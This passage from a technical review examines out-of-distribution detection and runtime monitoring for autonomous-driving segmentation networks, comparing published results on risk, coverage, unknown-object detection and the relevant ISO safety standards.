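The score was more useful for fog, because the detector mainly missed fog that did little harm to segmentation. Schmidt's group added three densities of artificial fog to Cityscapes images. In the lightest fog, AUROC was only 67.8%, but one network's mIoU was still 75.8%. In the densest fog, AUROC rose to 98.5% and the network's mIoU fell to 68.5%. A change of camera, by contrast, can be easy to detect whether or not it harms segmentation.

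### Keeping only the pixels close to the training data

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) measured how much of an image of unfamiliar streets a network can still label while keeping its errors below a set limit.

They used three segmentation networks already trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet, DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet backbone, and DeepLabv3+ with a smaller MobileNet backbone. The images from outside Cityscapes came from BDD100K, A2D2 and KITTI-360, a newer dataset from Karlsruhe. They used location data to make sure the test images came from different cities than the training images, and compared only the 19 Cityscapes benchmark classes.

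The method applies Mahalanobis distance to each pixel's 19 softmax shares:

1. Run the network on the Cityscapes training images and collect up to a million correctly labelled pixels for each class.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of their softmax shares, separately for each class.
3. For a new pixel, measure the distance from its softmax shares to the mean of its predicted class.
4. Accept the predicted label if the distance is below a threshold ε, and reject it otherwise.
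5. Compute risk and coverage for the accepted pixels, then repeat steps 4 and 5 with other thresholds.

Softmax outputs sum to one, so their covariance matrices have no inverse, and an implementation needs a small correction or a pseudo-inverse.

For one class, let TP be the pixels that the network correctly assigns to it, FP those it wrongly assigns to it, and FN those it misses. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

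risk = 1 − IoU of the accepted pixels

coverage = accepted pixels / labelled pixels

The IoU figures are averages over the classes, so risk differs from the share of wrong pixels. Suppose an image has 900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, and the network labels 20 of the pedestrian pixels as road. Then 2% of the pixels are wrong, but IoU is 97.8% for road and 80% for pedestrians, so risk is 11.1%. If the detector rejects 15 of the 20 wrong pixels and 15 correct road pixels, coverage falls to 97% and risk to 3.2%. Rejecting a few pixels can therefore reduce risk considerably if enough of them are mislabeled.

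### How much of the street remains

Henriksson and colleagues set two hypothetical safety requirements, risk of at most 15% and coverage of at least 50%. They counted a dataset as in-distribution if some threshold met both requirements. The table gives the results for DeepLabv3+ with the ResNet backbone.

| Test images | IoU without rejection | AUC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 80.95% | 0.88 | 98.67% |
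| KITTI-360 validation | 74.73% | 0.79 | 93.48% |
| BDD100K, USA | 57.45% | 0.73 | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.31% | 0.69 | 0.07% |
| A2D2 | 68.77% | 0.69 | 42.66% |

The AUC in this table measures how well distance separates pixel predictions worth accepting from those worth rejecting within a single dataset, not how well the detector tells one dataset from another. An AUC of 0.69 on A2D2 is therefore compatible with the 99.9% that Schmidt's group reported for telling A2D2 from Cityscapes, because a detector can recognise images from an unfamiliar camera almost perfectly and still be poor at finding the network's mistakes in them.

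On KITTI-360, the detector reduced risk from about 25% to 15% by rejecting only 6.5% of the pixels. To meet the same 15% limit on the American images of BDD100K, it could keep only 0.61% of the pixels, or about 5,600 of the 921,600 in an image. Keeping half of the pixels gave a risk of 28.59% on BDD100K and 15.24% on A2D2, just above the limit.

The method has difficulty detecting confident mistakes. If a wrong "road" pixel has nearly the same softmax shares as a typical correct one, the detector accepts both. With PSPNet, risk rose on several datasets as the threshold became stricter, because the detector removed correct predictions and kept wrong ones. PSPNet was the most accurate of the three networks on Cityscapes, but on the American images its IoU was more than ten points below that of DeepLabv3+ with ResNet.

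Whether a dataset counts as in-distribution also depends on the network. KITTI-360's validation images, taken in Karlsruhe, counted as in-distribution with PSPNet and the ResNet version of DeepLabv3+. With the MobileNet version, they counted as out-of-distribution because coverage at 15% risk was only 46.36%.

These results are a best case because the group chose thresholds separately for each image, with 60 steps between that image's smallest and largest distance. The group calls this "infeasible for online usage". A single fixed threshold would probably reject too much in some images and too little in others.

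Some of the measured errors may also come from the labels. A2D2 divides some Cityscapes classes more finely, for example by separating drivable cobblestones from normal streets, and the group matched classes only by name. A network that reasonably labeled cobblestones as "road" could be marked wrong. KITTI-360's labels follow the Cityscapes conventions, which may have helped it pass. But labels can't explain all the errors, because BDD100K uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes and had the worst results.

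The country seems to matter less than how the images were recorded. A2D2 and KITTI-360 both come from southern Germany, but only KITTI-360 passed. The ResNet version of DeepLabv3+ had almost the same IoU on the American and Israeli parts of BDD100K. BDD100K's cameras don't all face straight ahead, which may account for part of the drop. The comparison between countries is suggestive at best, because it includes only 362 Israeli images and three networks, and MobileNet lost more than five points between the two countries.

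### Unknown objects on unfamiliar streets

Most segmentation benchmarks can't measure how much harder it becomes to detect unknown objects when a car enters a new city, because their test images differ from the training images in objects, camera and place at once. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents the ISSU benchmark, designed to examine these changes separately.

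All of its images come from Indian roads. The training set has 3,436 images that show only known classes. One test set has 980 images from the same sources, with unknown objects such as water tanks, animals, road barricades and piles of sand. Another has 1,140 annotated video frames from a consumer dashcam with lower image quality. Annotators labelled the 19 Cityscapes classes and any unknown objects on the road or within two metres of it. They left auto-rickshaws out of the evaluation because they are common on Indian roads.

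The benchmark then lets researchers change one condition at a time. They test a change of place by training the detector on Cityscapes instead of Indian roads and running it on the same test images. They test a change of camera with the dashcam video, and a change of light by comparing clear daytime images with images from poor conditions such as night, rain and fog.

The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent, with unknown pixels as the positive class.

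| Detector | Outliers in training | Indian training, usual cameras | Cityscapes training, usual cameras | Indian training, dashcam | Cityscapes training, dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 6.2 / 56.5 | 4.8 / 80.7 |
| RbA | No | 75.7 / 73.4 | 43.3 / 97.3 | 36.5 / 94.9 | 15.7 / 98.5 |
| RbA | Yes | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 37.7 / 29.4 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
| UNO | Yes | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 92.9 | 30.4 / 89.7 | 37.2 / 92.4 |

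RbA trained with outliers flagged only 3.9% of known pixels as unknown when its training images came from Indian roads, but 80.7% when they came from Cityscapes. The test images and unknown objects were identical, so the difference must come from the training data. Those data differ in camera as well as place, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of geography.

Detection was also much worse on the dashcam video, though its clips show different scenes and objects. Unknown pixels are also rarer, at 1.2% instead of 2.2%, which lowers AP but not FPR95. After training on the Indian data, however, FPR95 also rose for all four detectors. UNO was a partial exception, with higher AP on the dashcam video after training on Cityscapes.

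In poor light, the AP of RbA trained with outliers fell only from 79.6% to 75.4%, but its FPR95 rose from 3.4% to 74.4%. RbA still ranked most unknown pixels correctly, but a minority had become so hard to detect that catching them meant flagging most of the scene. PixOOD's AP fell from 34.2% to 5.6%.

False alarms on this scale also severely degrade the segmentation. With Cityscapes training, RbA with outliers reached an IoU of 57.5% on the known classes. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels, it labeled so many known pixels "unknown" that IoU fell to 11.9%. With training on the Indian data, IoU fell only from 72.9% to 67.8%.

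The detectors ranked differently when tested on road surfaces alone. PixOOD's FPR95 rose only from 4.3% to 5.1% when its training data changed from Indian roads to Cityscapes, while that of RbA with outliers rose from 1.7% to 68.9%. Laskar and colleagues attribute the smaller effects in this test partly to roads looking much the same everywhere. A developer trying to detect road obstacles in a new country may therefore do better with PixOOD than with a detector trained on outliers.

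### Training for both kinds of change

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, found that training on outliers, a common way to detect unknown objects, made detectors more likely to flag known objects with an unfamiliar look, such as cars in unusual colours. Common methods of training networks to handle new conditions often made them miss unknown objects.

Their own method generates street images that contain new objects as well as changes of weather, time and place. A training loss then teaches the network to distinguish between the two. Let u be a pixel's uncertainty, where o marks unknown pixels, i known pixels in ordinary images, and c known pixels in altered images:

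loss = Σ max(0, λ₁ − (u_o − u_i)) + Σ max(0, λ₂ − (u_o − u_c)) + Σ max(0, λ₃ + (u_c − u_i))

The first two sums push the uncertainty of unknown pixels above that of known ones by set margins. The last sum keeps the uncertainty of an altered car or road from rising above that of an ordinary one.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs taken in bad weather or at night, to which an image generator had added unknown objects. All the networks below use DeepLabv3+.

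| Training | AP, unknown objects | FPR95 | mIoU, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 55.5% | 46.9% |
| Altered colours and blur | 2.1% | 72.8% | 48.6% |
| PEBAL, with outliers | 20.7% | 14.4% | 45.6% |
| RPL, with outliers | 77.8% | 1.2% | 46.4% |
| Gao's method | 82.4% | 1.0% | 54.1% |

Altering colours and blurring images improved segmentation slightly but made detection worse. PEBAL and RPL did the opposite, and only Gao's method clearly improved both. Its training objects also came from an image generator, which might have given it an advantage on generated test objects. But its AP was also three points higher than RPL's on the real photographs in RoadAnomaly, so that advantage can't be the only reason for its lead.

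### Flagging novelty or likely error

These experiments leave open what a monitor should look for. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it should look for wrong predictions, whether or not the input is familiar. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others.

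To see how far this differs from detecting novelty, the group simulated a perfect OOD detector using labels that identify each image's source dataset. They tested two networks, pairing CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. Even when the OOD images showed new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. With altered images, it also rejected many correct predictions. For example, one CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 80.4% of strongly brightened images, compared with 93.7% of the originals.

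The gap could be much larger on the road, where unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the network misclassifies every unfamiliar object and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 objects, it would make 100 errors on unfamiliar objects and 4,995 on familiar ones, so a perfect novelty detector would catch only about 2% of all errors. Still, each of those 100 errors may matter more, since mistaking a deer for a car is probably more dangerous than mistaking a van for one.

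Scoring networks on how well they detect novelty can also favour those that segment less accurately. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on Cityscapes and counted all images from IDD and from a bad-weather dataset as OOD. They scored each image by the network's average confidence over it. The networks that segmented best tended to be the worst at telling the datasets apart, and a small ResNet-18 was the best at it. If a network segments Indian streets well, its high confidence there is justified, but this test counts it as a failure. When de Jorge and colleagues instead measured how well confidence identified wrong pixels, the newer networks did best in bad weather, although the older ResNets were better on Cityscapes.

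Guérin's group also found that the ranking of monitors changes with what they are meant to detect, as Yang's group did on ImageNet. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, likewise treats errors as what monitors should detect.

There is also a good safety argument for flagging novelty. Hodge and colleagues point out that claims about a system's safety hold only within its operational design domain. Outside it, the network may get everything right, but nobody has shown that it will keep doing so. A monitor that responds only to signs of error would let the car continue without that evidence.

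Errors are also hard to define in advance. Researchers can count them in a labelled test set, but no test set contains every object a car will meet, and a monitor that detects past errors may miss new ones. The KITTI-360 results for different networks suggest that a network's scope changes with every retraining. But novelty detection can't find every gap in what the network has learned. Hodge's group gives the example of a traffic sign that the network failed to learn because of its training settings, even though overall accuracy was as high as possible.

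The two aims can be combined. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose three monitors in sequence and illustrate them with a network that finds runways in images from landing aircraft:

- A design-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits.
- A novelty monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual range of the training images.
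- An error monitor checks whether the network's internal values resemble those from its correct detections.

Under this scheme, most of what are called OOD detectors, including those based on softmax, energy or Mahalanobis distance, are error monitors because they use the network's features or outputs. An unusual feature vector could come from an unusual image or from the network failing on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore want developers to judge these detectors by whether the predictions they reject are wrong.

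They also evaluate monitors by their effect on the system. Safety gain measures the dangerous errors that a monitor stops, residual hazard measures those it lets through, and availability cost measures the correct predictions it rejects. A monitor that rejected every A2D2 frame would leave no residual hazard on A2D2, but the car couldn't use any camera predictions from those frames.

### What an alarm can trigger

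Henriksson's group stresses that rejecting a prediction does not by itself remove the risk, and wants the car to proceed with caution. A pedestrian is still in the road after the detector has rejected the label "pedestrian". The car's response to a rejection therefore has to suit the system. In SMIRK, for example, the detector prevented the car from braking for a construction worker.

How the car should respond also depends on how much of the image the detector rejects. If it rejects a small region in the lane, the car can slow down and treat the region as a possible obstacle. If it rejects most of the image, the cause may be fog, a dirty lens or a new camera, and the car may have to rely on other sensors or hand over control. A detector that rejects most of every frame in a new city gives the car little to act on, so a minimum coverage is as necessary as a maximum risk.

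Alarms can also lead to changes after the drive. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the immediate action for each alert, an assessment of its impact, and the steps to correct the underlying problem. The system should also log any evidence that contradicts its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough to use. Henriksson's group describes a similar process during development. Engineers test each part of the design domain and try to improve the network or detect where it fails. If neither works, they restrict the conditions in which the car may operate.

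International standards provide a framework for such arguments. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, including inadequate specifications and performance. One example is a working camera and an intact network that together mistake a deer for a car. The standard excludes faults covered by the older ISO 26262 series, so a broken camera could fall under different rules from a network that misreads a sharp picture.

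ISO 21448 also has a chapter on activities during operation, with sections on what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve problems. A monitor's alarms could supply evidence for that work. The British standards body lists ISO 21448 as current but under review, and the standard's stage code has marked it for revision since October 2025.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Henriksson's group wrote their paper while it was still in preparation, and listed it among the standards meant to fill gaps left by ISO 26262. Many of the methods in ISO 26262 don't suit neural networks.

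ISO says its 2022 standard provides a general framework for arguments and guidance on measures, so developers must derive and justify limits for their own systems. The limits of 15% risk and 50% coverage are only examples, and Henriksson's group applies them to the network alone. The group expects stricter requirements for the complete perception system.
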